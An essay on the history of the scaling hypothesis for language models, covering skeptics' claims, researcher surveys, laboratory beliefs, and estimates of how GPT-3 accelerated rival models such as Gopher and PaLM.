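Aaronson had no definition of general intelligence either, but thought he didn't need one. He imagined a machine that says whatever Albert Einstein would have said, a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours. Aaronson thought almost anyone would call that superintelligent. Pinker answered that Einstein was not exceptional on many subjects, and that a thousandfold speedup barely matters in a search through all possible theories, because their number grows exponentially with their complexity. Aaronson replied that the imagined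 machine would already have Einstein's talent for finding promising theories.

Aaronson and Pinker disagreed about what performance can show. Aaronson listed things that observers would learn by 2030, such as whether larger models could reject absurd premises, avoid contradicting themselves and produce original mathematical proofs. He would count success on these as evidence about intelligence. Pinker held that a claim about intelligence has to specify a mechanism, and a list of successes doesn't do that. Results can greatly change the views of someone who shares Aaronson's standard, but for Pinker they answer only the engineering question of what the machines can do.

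Alexander made a different argument, based on the size of the human brain. GPT-2 had about one billion parameters and GPT-3 about 100 billion, while the brain has 100 trillion by an estimate he called irresponsible. If the comparison means anything, Marcus was testing systems far smaller than a brain and concluding that no larger one would work. The argument shows that GPT-3's mistakes did not refute the scaling hypothesis. But it could also be used to excuse nearly any mistake by a model with fewer than 100 trillion parameters, so it is not evidence for the hypothesis.

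Alexander was a prominent defender of scaling, but his forecasts were more cautious than his account of the cycle. He gave a 66% chance that by 2030 a language model based on deep learning would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning. He gave only a 40% chance to the strong form of the scaling view, in which general intelligence arrives without any new paradigm, apart from necessities such as sensors and a longer context.

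### Size against later training

Developers have since added most of what Brown and colleagues suggested in 2020. They also use reinforcement learning to reward correct solutions, and let models run code or search the web. So when a 2026 system solves a problem that GPT-2 could not, this does not show that scaling up text prediction alone would have been enough.

*Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, a forum post from 2025, argued that reasoning models, which can check their work before answering, are still fundamentally language models with a lot of extra reinforcement learning. That is a fair reply to critics who say language models are a dead end, but it doesn't support the claim that nothing needed to be added to them. Marcus can also count some of the additions in his favor, because a model that writes and runs a program to do a calculation is using explicit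 symbols, as he had recommended.

GPT-4's ability to answer multiple-choice exam questions came almost entirely from pretraining. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI gave its average score as 73.7% before training on human feedback and 74.0% after. Training on feedback mattered much more for how people judged a model's answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), by Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, found that people preferred the output of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to that of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

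Reinforcement learning has had a larger effect on models' performance in mathematics. *DeepSeek-R1*, a January 2025 report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, described training a pretrained model with rewards for correct answers and for following a set format. The model's accuracy on an American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, with no increase in its size.

Researchers dispute what this training adds. Yang Yue, Zhiqi Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after it in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* The trained versions did better with one attempt at each problem, but with many attempts the original versions solved as many problems or more. In the models they tested, reinforcement learning seemed mainly to make the model choose good solutions that it could already produce occasionally. If that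 holds generally, pretraining supplied most of the ability, and later training made it dependable. The distinction matters less to users, who can't benefit from a correct answer that appears once in 200 attempts unless they can recognize it.

These comparisons support a strong form of the competence claim, that scaling up prediction produces broad abilities, including some that skeptics thought impossible, but not the view that prediction alone produces reliable systems.

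### Capability in late 2026

AI models have produced original mathematical proofs, Aaronson's most demanding example, well before 2030. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI says the results without such proofs could contain errors.

Performance on unfamiliar tasks still depends heavily on the software around the model. In July 2025 Marcus cited poor scores on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles from a series meant to test reasoning on new problems. Its successor, ARC-AGI-3, puts systems into small interactive environments, all of which people can solve. When ARC Prize, the organization behind the tests, released it in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored under 1%. In September, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's new model scored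 62.7% with the standard software that ARC Prize uses to compare models. On the same day it scored 99.9% with software that included OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. By then, skeptics could no longer cite the test as proof of a basic limit, as they could have in March.

### Which skeptical claims survived

Several claims about what language models could not do have turned out to be false. GPT-3 showed that a pure language model can add, at least with small numbers. Bisk and colleagues were wrong that larger models had little more to gain on LAMBADA. Later models overcame the failures in Marcus's trophy and dry cleaner's examples, although additional training may have helped. The Winograd schemas, designed as a test of common sense, no longer separate people from machines.

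Other claims have held up. McCoy and colleagues and Niven and Kao were right that a high benchmark score can reflect shortcuts, and GPT-3's developers agreed. Linzen was right that these models need far more text than people do. Marcus was right that GPT-3 and its immediate successors were unreliable, and that success on a published example does not establish a general skill. Developers later added feedback and rewards to language models, which fits LeCun's doubts about relying on text prediction alone, but they did not replace the models.

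Scores cannot settle whether a model means what it writes, or whether a model trained only on form can understand, because those disputes are about what meaning is. Marcus's claim that models lack a world model could be tested only if he said which errors would disappear once a model had one. Better models cannot refute the claim as long as any new failure counts as evidence for it and no success counts against it.

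## How widely the scaling hypothesis was held before GPT-3

How many people believed in scaling before May 2020 depends on which claim is meant. Nearly everyone in NLP expected a larger model to predict text somewhat better. Far fewer expected better prediction to bring broad ability, and only a small group thought that existing methods would lead to general intelligence with enough computation. Nobody seems to have polled researchers on these claims at the time, so the evidence consists of a survey from 2022, recollections from 2025, remarks in the press, and the models that companies chose to build.

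### The 2022 survey of NLP researchers

The best figures come from a survey conducted in May and June 2022, two years after GPT-3 and five months before ChatGPT. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, reported the answers of 327 people who had each co-authored at least two papers at ACL venues in the previous three years. They counted 6,323 people who met that condition, so about 5% responded. Julian Michael, the first author, had earlier replied to Bender and Koller's octopus paper.

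Respondents could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree with each statement, with no neutral option. They also predicted how many colleagues would agree. The percentages leave out people who called a statement ill-posed, felt too poorly informed to judge, or preferred not to answer.

| Statement, shortened | Agreed | What it bears on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to practically solve any important NLP problem | 17% | An extreme form of the competence claim |
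| Some important problems will require explicit linguistic structure | 50% | Whether scale is enough |
| Some important problems will require strong inductive biases designed by experts | 51% | Whether scale is enough |
| Recent large-scale modeling is a significant step toward artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 57% | A moderate belief in scale |
| Some model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense | 51% | The understanding claim |
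| The field focuses too much on scaling up models | 72% | What researchers should work on |

Respondents could agree with the first statement only if they believed that scaled-up versions of established techniques would handle every important application of NLP. Someone who expected scaling to solve translation and summarization but not legal advice had to disagree. The statement was easier to agree with in one respect, because it allowed for all the computation and data that could exist this century. The 17% who agreed therefore don't include people who expected scaling to solve most important applications but not all of them.

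Other answers give a rough idea of how common that middle position was. Since 57% saw large-scale modeling as a significant step toward AGI and only 17% thought scaling was enough for NLP, at least about 40% must have seen it as a significant step but rejected the claim that scaling was enough. By the same arithmetic, at least about a third rejected both that claim and the need for linguistic structure. They presumably thought NLP needed something else, such as a new way of training. When Michael and colleagues asked what would produce the most influential advances of the next ten years, the most common answer, at 33%, was better formulation of problems and tasks. Respondents had expected their colleagues to choose hardware and data.

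Some of the 72% who saw too much focus on scale may have expected larger models to work but still wanted the field to spend its time on something else. Agreement with this statement correlated with the belief that private companies had too much influence (0.43) and with concern about the carbon footprint of training (0.38). Part of the opposition was thus about who controlled the research and how it affected the environment.

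Respondents greatly overestimated one another's enthusiasm for scaling. On average they predicted that 47% would agree with the first statement, nearly three times the true figure and the largest error in the survey. People who have no idea tend to guess near the middle, which may explain some of this error. But it cannot explain the predictions about linguistic structure and expert-designed biases. About half of the respondents agreed with those statements, and the average predictions were still at least 12 points too low.

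The sample has known biases. Respondents chose to take part, and 37% of them had heard about the survey on Twitter, so the 17% figure could be off by more than the margin of about four points either way that a random sample would have. People in the United States made up 58% of respondents but 35% of ACL members. This particularly affects the understanding question, because 61% of respondents in the United States thought a text-only model could understand language, against 31% in Europe. If the respondents from elsewhere are typical of researchers outside the United States, weighting the answers to match ACL membership would lower the overall figure from 51% to about 46%.

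The survey also leaned toward academia, where about 73% of respondents worked. Sam Bowman, who co-wrote it, told Quanta Magazine that the industry researchers who did much of the early work on scaling had never been closely engaged with academic NLP, and that NLP researchers saw them as outsiders. Many of the strongest believers in scaling may not have published the two ACL papers that Michael and colleagues required for inclusion in the results.

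### From 2022 back to 2019

The respondents answered after GPT-3 and Google's PaLM had given researchers two more years of evidence for scaling. This evidence probably persuaded more people than it put off, which suggests that fewer than 17% would have agreed with the first statement in 2019. About 80% of respondents reported publishing their first NLP research in 2019 or earlier, so most were already in the field by then.

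The 17% is still only a loose upper limit, because "existing techniques" covered more in 2022 than in 2019. By 2022, researchers had learned to prompt models with examples and to train them on human feedback. Someone might have rejected the statement in 2019, when it would have meant bigger versions of BERT, and accepted it in 2022 without changing their mind about scale.

The debate over language models had also become more hostile, which could have pushed the answers the other way. Tom McCoy, the first author of the HANS study, recalled in Quanta's oral history that people at this time were asking one another whether they were for or against large language models. Kalika Bali of Microsoft Research India left Twitter because of the stress. Some respondents may have rejected the scaling statement because it sounded like the other side's slogan. Michael and colleagues warned that the answers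 probably reflect something between belief and signaling.

Views did not divide neatly into camps, however. Michael and colleagues looked for groups of opinions that varied together, and the largest, a contrast between enthusiasts and skeptics about scale, accounted for only 11.7% of the variation. Views on whether models could understand language correlated fairly weakly (0.30) with views on whether scaling was enough.

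The 57% of respondents who saw progress toward AGI can't be used to estimate opinion in 2019, because the "recent developments" they were judging included GPT-3.

### What researchers remember

Quanta Magazine's 2025 oral history gives a more direct view of the earlier period. Its author interviewed 19 current and former NLP researchers and spent four months on the piece, according to Curious For Living's *I wrote an oral history of how LLMs ate NLP, AMA*. The interviews therefore took place about five years after GPT-3 appeared, when the researchers already knew what had followed.

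Several people remembered dismissing the Transformer when Google introduced it in 2017. Ellie Pavlick recalled a workshop in New York where Jakob Uszkoreit, one of its inventors, stressed how little the design owed to any insight about language. Most of her fellow academics concluded that it was a collection of hacks. McCoy's research team considered studying Transformers that summer but decided they were a passing fad. Ray Mooney of the University of Texas at Austin thought the design was conceptually wrong for language, and still does, but he had not realized that it could do amazing things when trained on a lot of data.

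Nazneen Rajani, then one of Mooney's doctoral students, recalled that his response to the Transformer paper in a reading group was lukewarm, while she and other students thought the paper looked like a turning point. However, memories of 2017 mostly concern the promise of the architecture rather than the promise of making it a thousand times larger.

Bowman recalled that the background assumption after BERT was that "Transformers aren't going to get much better than BERT without new breakthroughs". He helped run the GLUE leaderboard and often had to check that new results were genuine. He noticed that more and more of them came from applying old or simple ideas at a larger scale, and he became convinced that scale would largely determine how much the models improved.

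Records from the time support the first part of this account better than the second. Bowman co-wrote SuperGLUE, whose team had expected the gap between machines and people to be difficult to close. He may well have changed his mind between May 2019, when that paper appeared, and October, when T5 nearly closed the gap. Bowman now works at Anthropic, a company that builds large models, and people in that position may remember their early conviction as firmer than it was. Recollections could also err in the opposite direction and understate how many researchers expected the change, because a sudden upheaval makes a better story if nobody saw it coming.

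Another problem with Bowman's statement about the background assumption is that it describes what other people believed. The 2022 survey found that NLP researchers were bad at judging this even when asked about the present, and they overestimated enthusiasm for scale. Nobody knows whether they would have overestimated or underestimated it in 2019.

Michael recalled that, as a doctoral student, he saw benchmark work turn into "a scaling game", in which larger models would sooner or later reach the top score on any test. He accepted that this would happen but did not find it interesting. Surveys and histories easily miss this position. Someone who held it believed much of the competence claim but did not promote it, and would have looked like a skeptic to a scaling enthusiast.

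Tal Linzen said that five, seven or ten years earlier he would never have thought a language model could follow a typed instruction. GPT-2 had already produced summaries on request in February 2019, though poor ones. Linzen's remark suggests that people gave little weight to the method working at all.

### What people said at the time

Statements from 2019 and early 2020 were made without hindsight, but the press mostly quoted prominent people, and few of them addressed language models in particular. Axios' *A reality check for AI hubris* (2019) described a field divided over whether deep learning could give machines even a basic understanding of the world. Pedro Domingos of the University of Washington said the struggle went back decades and that "people on either side of it think the others are crazy". The dispute was about neural networks in general. Someone could side with them, as LeCun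 and Bengio did, and still expect progress to come from new designs.

Jerome Pesenti, who ran both research and applied AI at Facebook, told Wired in December 2019 that deep learning got better and could handle broader tasks as it was scaled up. But he said that the cost of the leading experiments was rising tenfold every year and had reached seven figures in dollars, and that nobody could afford nine or ten figures. He concluded that the field would hit a wall at some point.

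Pesenti thus accepted a moderate version of the competence claim but doubted that anyone could afford to scale much further. GPT-3 did not prove him wrong, since *The Scaling Hypothesis*, by Gwern Branwen, puts the computing cost of its training at roughly $5 million, which is still seven figures. The cost of GPT-4 three years later did, at more than $100 million according to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Pesenti had underestimated what investors would pay once they had seen results.

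Pesenti was also skeptical of the idea of AGI. Fortune (2020) reported in January that he hated the term, although LeCun had set up Facebook's AI laboratory with the explicit goal of creating human-like intelligence. In a later podcast, Weights & Biases' *Jerome Pesenti — Large Language Models, PyTorch, and Meta*, he was excited by the progress of language models but still skeptical of the term. His views show why it is misleading to divide people of that period into believers and doubters.

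Naveen Rao, who ran Intel's AI products group, expressed a similar worry about hardware. According to BigDATAwire's *Deep Learning Has Hit a Wall, Intel's Rao Says* (2019), he argued that neural networks were growing faster than the machines that ran them, and that engineers would have to rethink how processors, memory and networks worked together. Intel hoped to sell the solution, so Rao had a commercial reason to stress the problem. His argument depends on customers wanting larger networks, and he did not claim that larger networks would perform badly.

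### Forecasts on the record

Few people wrote down a forecast that could be checked against GPT-3. Kaplan and colleagues had predicted only the loss. In December 2020, Gwern wrote that nobody was on record as having successfully predicted the specific capabilities of GPT-2 or GPT-3.

Some older forecasts estimated when computers would be powerful enough for human-level AI. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, argued in 1998 that AI had made little progress for decades because researchers lacked computing power. He expected affordable machines to match small animals in the 2010s and people in the 2020s. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had long forecast AGI for about 2028. Gwern cites both men to argue that recent progress was easy to foresee for anyone who listened to the right people, but he chose them after the fact. A fair test would also require counting equally confident forecasts about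 computing power that turned out to be wrong, and checking whether Moravec or Legg had expected text prediction to be the method.

In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed a much larger group, asking 352 machine-learning researchers when AI would reach particular achievements. The respondents' combined forecast was that AI would be able to write a high-school essay by 2026. That was a fairly optimistic prediction, made before the Transformer existed, but it does not show how the researchers thought AI would gain that ability. A respondent could have expected capable language systems within a decade without having any faith in scaling.

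Gwern himself did not expect GPT-3 to perform so well. Although he knew the papers on scaling laws, he thought the results of models such as Megatron-LM, T5 and Turing-NLG suggested that the curves had started to bend, and that it might be hard to justify scaling past 100 billion parameters. If someone who followed this research closely before May 2020 expected the trend to weaken, firm belief that it would continue must have been rare outside the laboratories that were measuring it.

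### What the large models show about belief

Gwern suggests giving more weight to what people do than to what they say. Nvidia, Google and Microsoft each trained a model with 8 billion parameters or more between August 2019 and February 2020, so someone at each company thought a model of that size was worth the money.

A company can pay for a large model without being convinced that it will work. If a training run costs $5 million and a broadly capable model would be worth $500 million, the run is a good bet for anyone who puts the chance of success above 1%.

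The three companies also had other reasons for building these models. Nvidia sells processors, and Megatron-LM demonstrated how to train one network across hundreds of them. Microsoft announced Turing-NLG together with training software that it wanted other developers to use for their own large models. Google's researchers systematically compared training methods at a modest size, then scaled up the best recipe to produce T5. A company could have these motives without believing that scaling leads to general intelligence, or even that another tenfold increase would be worthwhile.

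The increases in model size fit this reading. Megatron-LM had about 5.5 times as many parameters as GPT-2. T5 was 1.3 times as large as Megatron-LM, and Turing-NLG was 1.5 times as large as T5. GPT-3 was ten times as large as Turing-NLG. A team that goes from 11 billion parameters to 17 billion only needs to believe that a small increase will help a little. OpenAI's decision to go straight to 175 billion is stronger evidence that it believed in scaling, although the decision was less risky because OpenAI could use the scaling laws to estimate the loss in advance.

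Microsoft made the largest bet on the scaling hypothesis in 2019, when it invested $1 billion in OpenAI. *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, a podcast interview with David Luan, OpenAI's former vice president of engineering, connects the investment with a demonstration of GPT-2. But Microsoft was investing in the whole laboratory, which was also known for game-playing systems and robotics, and OpenAI agreed to do its computing on Microsoft's cloud.

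Universities trained no models comparable in size to GPT-3. Gwern took this as a sign of indifference and even disgust, and the 2022 survey gives his reading some support. But the lack of such models is weak evidence of what academics believed. Gwern also estimated that GPT-3 cost as much as employing more than five machine-learning researchers for a year, so even a professor who was fully convinced of the scaling hypothesis could not have afforded to act on it.

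### Gwern's account of the laboratories

Gwern gave the best-known description of what the major AI labs believed about scaling. In his view, OpenAI held the strong scaling hypothesis and was risking the company on it. DeepMind held a weaker version, in which general intelligence requires large networks but researchers must first find the right algorithm for each part of the mind. He thought Google Brain, the other large AI group at Google, was too practical to be interested in such speculation. Gwern did not work at any of these labs and presented the account as his impression.

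Testimony from OpenAI mostly supports him. In the summer of 2019 Ilya Sutskever said, "Give it the compute, give it the data, and it will do amazing things." Karen Hao, who had interviewed the company's staff for MIT Technology Review, reported in February 2020 that OpenAI leaned almost entirely toward the view that the necessary techniques already existed and researchers needed only to scale and combine them. She placed most other researchers between this view and the belief that AI needed a new paradigm. Her article is especially valuable because it came out three months before GPT-3.

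People at OpenAI also described coming to believe in scaling after its results surprised them. The company had used reinforcement learning to train OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's founders, recalled that some colleagues had earlier thought reinforcement learning might be a dead end, and that the team was surprised to find existing methods working extremely well at sufficient scale. Greg Brockman, another founder, said that they kept waiting to hit a wall and never seemed to.

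The clearest evidence that OpenAI's position was more moderate than Gwern suggests is the GPT-3 paper's warning about the limits of pure text prediction. Sutskever and Dario Amodei, both of whom Gwern names as believers, co-wrote the paper. They may have held a strong hypothesis about scaling neural networks in general and a weaker one about scaling language models. Gwern's definition allows for that, since it includes training larger networks on all kinds of tasks and data. But readers who use "the scaling hypothesis" to mean that GPT-3 only had to get bigger attribute to OpenAI a view that its paper rejected.

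The evidence for DeepMind's view is thinner. Gwern inferred it largely from the company's projects, such as Agent57, a game-playing system that combined many separate techniques. DeepMind had enough computing power to train a model like GPT-3. By OpenAI's estimates, GPT-3's training took only about twice as much computation as DeepMind had used in 2017 for AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself to play Go. DeepMind was willing to use that much computation once it trusted a method, so its failure to build a model like GPT-3 suggests doubts about language models more than doubts about computation.

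Opinion inside DeepMind also varied. Gwern was unsure whether Legg shared the view he attributed to Demis Hassabis, the company's chief executive. Matthew Botvinick, a neuroscientist there, described how one of DeepMind's systems had learned to learn without anyone designing it to. He said this was bound to happen in any system that has a memory and trains on a series of related tasks. The idea that a general ability can appear without being designed is a large part of the case for scale, though Botvinick was not talking about size.

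Gwern's claim about Google Brain is the least well supported. Luan worked at OpenAI before leading Google's work on large language models, so he saw both companies first-hand. Summify's *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, a machine-written summary of an interview with him, attributes Google's delay to an internal market in which researchers spent credits on computing time. Such a market could hold back a large project that many people believed in, because no single team would have enough credits. But managers who were certain of the scaling hypothesis could have changed the rules, so the system also reflects their priorities.

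Google's publications suggest that the company had at least some interest in scaling. T5 was the largest model in its class when it appeared. In January 2020 Google presented Meena, a chatbot. Raters found versions of Meena more humanlike the better they predicted text, which is direct evidence for the competence claim. Emily Bender also recalled Timnit Gebru, then at Google, telling her that colleagues kept pushing to build a model bigger than OpenAI's. This account is second-hand, and it is unclear whether the pressure began before GPT-3. Google probably employed many people who believed moderately in scaling, but few who would have bet the company's computing power on it.

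### A later survey

In March 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a report on the future of AI research that included a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. About 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. That looks similar to 2022, when 83% rejected the view that scaling was enough.

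The NLP researchers surveyed in 2022 judged whether scaling could solve every important problem with language, while the AI researchers surveyed in 2025 judged whether it could produce general intelligence, a much harder goal. By 2025, "current approaches" also included models that developers had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length. A researcher could have become far more optimistic about large models between the two surveys and still have answered no both times.

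The populations also differ, so we cannot tell from the figures how many people changed their minds. But the figures do show that a majority of academics in 2025 still doubted that existing methods were sufficient, even though most of the failures that skeptics had pointed to in 2019 had gone away. Doubts had shifted from what language models could do with language to whether they could do everything else.

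### How many people believed each claim

Almost all NLP researchers in 2019 would have accepted the first half of the loss claim, that larger models predict text better. Few would have endorsed the second half, that the improvement would continue at a predictable rate as models grew another hundredfold. Evidence for a regular trend in language models was scattered until January 2020, and even afterwards a well-informed enthusiast like Gwern expected the trend to weaken.

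More people believed weak versions of the competence claim than strong ones. By late 2019 most people who followed the leaderboards probably expected larger models to keep raising scores after fine-tuning, at least for a while. Only a minority of academic NLP researchers, probably a small one, expected size alone to produce a model that could do many tasks from instructions and a few examples. That expectation was more common at the companies building large models, and most common at OpenAI.

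Before GPT-3, a sizable minority of NLP researchers would probably have accepted the weakest form of the understanding claim, that some text-only model could understand language in some sense. About half accepted it in 2022, and GPT-3 had likely raised the number. Far fewer would have said that the models of 2019 were progressing toward understanding. The strong scaling hypothesis had very little support in academic NLP, almost certainly less than the 17% who accepted the narrower statement about NLP problems in 2022. Its adherents were a small group concentrated at OpenAI, with a few at other laboratories and some independent writers. Several of them were surprised by how well scaling worked.

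## Whether doubters would have delayed adoption without GPT-3

Suppose nobody had published a language model with 175 billion parameters in mid-2020 or opened one to users, but everything before then had happened as it did. Kaplan and colleagues would still have published their scaling laws in January 2020. Google and Microsoft would still have had models with 11 billion and 17 billion parameters, and computing would have kept getting cheaper. Researchers would have had the same reasons to expect a larger model to make better predictions, but they could not have tried one. Several people behind GPT-3 and the scaling laws, including Dario Amodei, Jared Kaplan and Tom Brown, later founded Anthropic, which is one reason people ask how much difference GPT-3's release made.

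The delay would have differed between groups. For rival laboratories, adoption meant training comparable models. For academic researchers, it meant studying such models or using them in place of their own systems, and for the public, it meant using products built on them. A professor who thought scaling was a dead end could choose not to study or use GPT-3, but she had no say in what Google trained.

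### What changed when people tried GPT-3

OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper on 28 May 2020 and began letting selected people use the model two weeks later. Accounts of the paper's reception differ. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern Branwen complained that researchers had shown remarkably little interest. Tom McCoy told Quanta Magazine that everyone had just read the paper and was gossiping about it.

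Public interest is easier to measure. Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1% to 2% of their peak for six weeks after the paper came out, then peaked in the week of 19 July. Toby Shevlane, who studied how laboratories share AI research, found that tweets about the model rose that month from almost none to about 900 every three hours. The most popular tweets showed GPT-3 writing working computer code, so most people noticed the model when they saw somebody use it.

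Using GPT-3 also changed some researchers' minds. Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford University, planned to expose it as a "party trick" by asking it logic questions. He recalled trying repeatedly, then having to admit to his research group that it was much more than that. Chris Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania tried it on the topics of his recent doctoral students' dissertations. He felt that he could reproduce in a month what had taken a student five years, and he calls the experience a "career-existential crisis". Yejin Choi, who studies common-sense reasoning, found GPT-2's common-sense knowledge almost worthless and GPT-3's about two-thirds good.

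These accounts are the best evidence for a long delay. Potts could have read GPT-3's scores in the paper, but he gave up his suspicion only after his own attempts to confirm it failed. Without access to GPT-3, people like him might have gone on doubting until another company offered access to a comparable model. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, did so in August 2021, but it had GPT-3's example to follow.

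Even people who were impressed by GPT-3 did not necessarily believe in scaling. Liam Dugan, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, recalled that everyone he showed the model to was blown away. Yet when he read the 2022 survey of NLP researchers, he still thought people who expected scaling to produce general intelligence were crazy, and he dismissed them until ChatGPT appeared.

Many academics also avoided working on GPT-3. Sam Bowman said that for a while the field frowned on studies mainly about it, because it was a private system that researchers had to pay to use. Some dismissed such work as "API science", after the interface through which OpenAI sold access. Anna Rogers, a computational linguist, saw no point in making another benchmark, because testing GPT-3 seemed to her like free product testing for OpenAI. These objections were about ownership and whether others could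 repeat the results, so a more capable model would not have resolved them. Much of academic NLP held back for two years even with GPT-3 available, so the model's release affected the field as a whole less than it affected Potts or Callison-Burch.

### The models that followed

On 26 October 2020, 152 days after GPT-3 by his count, Gwern noted that no other model had come near it. No other model of a similar design was even larger than Microsoft's Turing-NLG. He attributed this to a lack of conviction at DeepMind and Google.

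Publication dates misled him. DeepMind began training Gopher, which was larger than GPT-3, the following month but did not announce it for a year. Ben Cottier collected such dates in his 2022 study for Rethink Priorities, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training | Publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | Finished around October 2019, by Cottier's guess | May 2020 |
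| PanGu-α | Huawei and partners | 200 billion | Unclear | April 2021 |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver | 204 billion | Unclear | May 2021 |
| Jurassic-1 Jumbo | AI21 Labs | 178 billion | Unclear | August 2021 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | November to December 2020 | December 2021 |
| PaLM | Google | 540 billion | Finished perhaps a few months before publication | April 2022 |
| OPT-175B | Meta | 175 billion | Finished around January 2022 | May 2022 |

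Parameter counts alone can also mislead. Huawei and its partners appear to have trained the largest PanGu-α too little to match GPT-3. When DeepMind announced Gopher, Fortune (2021) mentioned much larger systems, including one from Google with 1.6 trillion parameters and one from Alibaba with 10 trillion. Those two used only a small fraction of their parameters for each token, so they were not ten or fifty times as powerful as GPT-3.

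DeepMind published Gopher 18 months after OpenAI published GPT-3. It had trained the model about seven months after GPT-3's publication, although OpenAI had probably finished training GPT-3 well before publishing it. Geoffrey Irving, who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, told Cottier that the Gopher team had begun scaling up language models soon after he arrived, to use them in AI safety research, and that GPT-3 then added "an organizational push".

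DeepMind already had a reason to build larger language models, and GPT-3 probably made the project bigger or faster. A senior member of OpenAI's staff told Shevlane that they had delayed the GPT-3 paper by some months and had worried throughout that somebody else would publish first. But no comparable model appeared in public for a year, which Cottier took as a sign that most of the later projects began after GPT-3.

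### Cottier's estimate of the delay

Cottier studied nine language models in detail, including GPT-3. Seven met his definition of a GPT-3-like model, which required a similar design and at least 10²³ arithmetic operations in training. The other two were clearly less capable, but he included them for other reasons. He spent about 500 hours on the project and consulted about 30 experts, 17 of whom had worked on large language models.

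He found that the cost of computing held developers back most, followed by the difficulty of finding skilled engineers. Publicity about GPT-3 sped them up most, ahead of donated computing and free software for training large models. DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computers, but according to Rethink Priorities, they had not realized how useful such models would be or how predictable the gains from scaling were. This is the most direct evidence that doubt delayed anyone, and it concerns doubt inside the laboratories.

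Cottier's best guess was that knowledge of GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's and Google's work on scaling by six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. To reach this figure, he first estimated when people would have expected a model that used as much computation as GPT-3, about 3 × 10²³ operations.

| Method | Expected date after GPT-3's publication | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extend the average growth in training computation | About 25 months | 30% |
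| Allow for ambitious projects that use ten times the average | 2 months | 50% |
| Ask one researcher who had trained large models | 12 months | 20% |

The first figure is itself a weighted average of five trend lines, which gave dates from 9 to 75 months after GPT-3. Combining the three methods gives:

0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 11 months

Cottier then used his judgement to lower this figure to six months. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, had told him that GPT-3 impressed researchers as engineering but did not surprise them. He also thought the trends did not reflect the laboratories' growing interest in language models since 2018. He kept the interval wide because he knew almost nothing about DeepMind's and Google's plans in 2020.

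The estimate depends heavily on the weights given to the three methods. Cottier suspected that the first method gave too late a date, because it predicts when an average project would use as much computation as GPT-3, and the most ambitious project would get there sooner. Without that method, the estimate falls from 11 months to about five. Google's Meena, published four months before GPT-3, used about a third as much computation as GPT-3.

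Spending on computation is also an imperfect measure of belief in scaling language models. The trends suggest when another laboratory would have spent as much as OpenAI did, but that laboratory could have spent it on another game-playing system. On the other hand, the delay could have been shorter than Cottier's figure, because he could not separate the effects of inside knowledge, the GPT-3 paper and the publicity. Even if OpenAI had not released GPT-3, rumors about it could have reached DeepMind, and anyone who read Kaplan and colleagues' paper would have learned that the loss was likely to keep falling.

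Cottier estimated only how much time GPT-3 initially saved DeepMind and Google, not what would have happened to academic research or public use without it. The time saved could also have grown or shrunk later. A laboratory that starts six months late may catch up by copying published methods, or fall further behind because investors have already funded its competitors.

### Falling costs

A skeptical company would have found it cheaper every year to change its mind. Gwern cited an estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of performance halves every 16 months. If GPT-3 cost $5 million to train in 2020, a similar model would cost this much two years later:

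$5 million × 2^(−24/16) ≈ $1.8 million

Cottier's estimates start higher and fall faster. He estimated that the final training run cost $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for OPT-175B, Meta's replication of it, a sevenfold drop in two years. His totals, including earlier experiments and failed attempts, were $49 million and $6 million. Part of the saving came from a new generation of Nvidia processors, which could be up to six times as efficient for this work. The figures are rough, and GPT-3's total could be anywhere from $15 million to $130 million, but a large fall in cost is hard to dispute.

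Cheaper hardware would have arrived without GPT-3. Some of the other savings might not have arrived, because Meta could follow the settings OpenAI had published instead of searching for its own. EleutherAI, a volunteer group that formed in July 2020 to replicate GPT-3, probably would not have existed. In February 2022 it released a 20-billion-parameter model, trained on computing that a cloud company provided for free.

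### What the skeptics could have stopped

Rejecting a company's papers would not have stopped it from training a model. OpenAI published GPT-2 on its own website, and DeepMind announced Gopher without waiting for a journal. Academic values could still have influenced decisions inside a laboratory. In *Why didn't DeepMind build GPT3?*, a former DeepMind employee argues that an organization that measures itself by papers in elite venues is unlikely to invest heavily in a project with no clear route to publication. Reviewers often rejected engineering work for "lack of novelty". GPT-3 also had no target like beating a Go champion, so nobody could say in advance when it would count as a success.

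This helps explain why DeepMind did not go first, but it is weaker evidence that doubts would have delayed the company for long, since Gopher was in training within six months of the GPT-3 paper. Some reviewers were also receptive. In December 2020, NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, gave the GPT-3 paper one of its best-paper awards.

Critics had no more control over money or staff. Microsoft financed OpenAI and did not need linguists' approval to invest. When public money entered the field on a large scale, it paid for another large model, BLOOM. French research agencies provided computing worth €3 million for this open model, which an international group of researchers released in 2022. A boycott by academics would also have hurt OpenAI less than most laboratories because, as the former DeepMind employee points out, comparatively few of GPT-3's authors had traditional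 elite backgrounds in academic machine learning.

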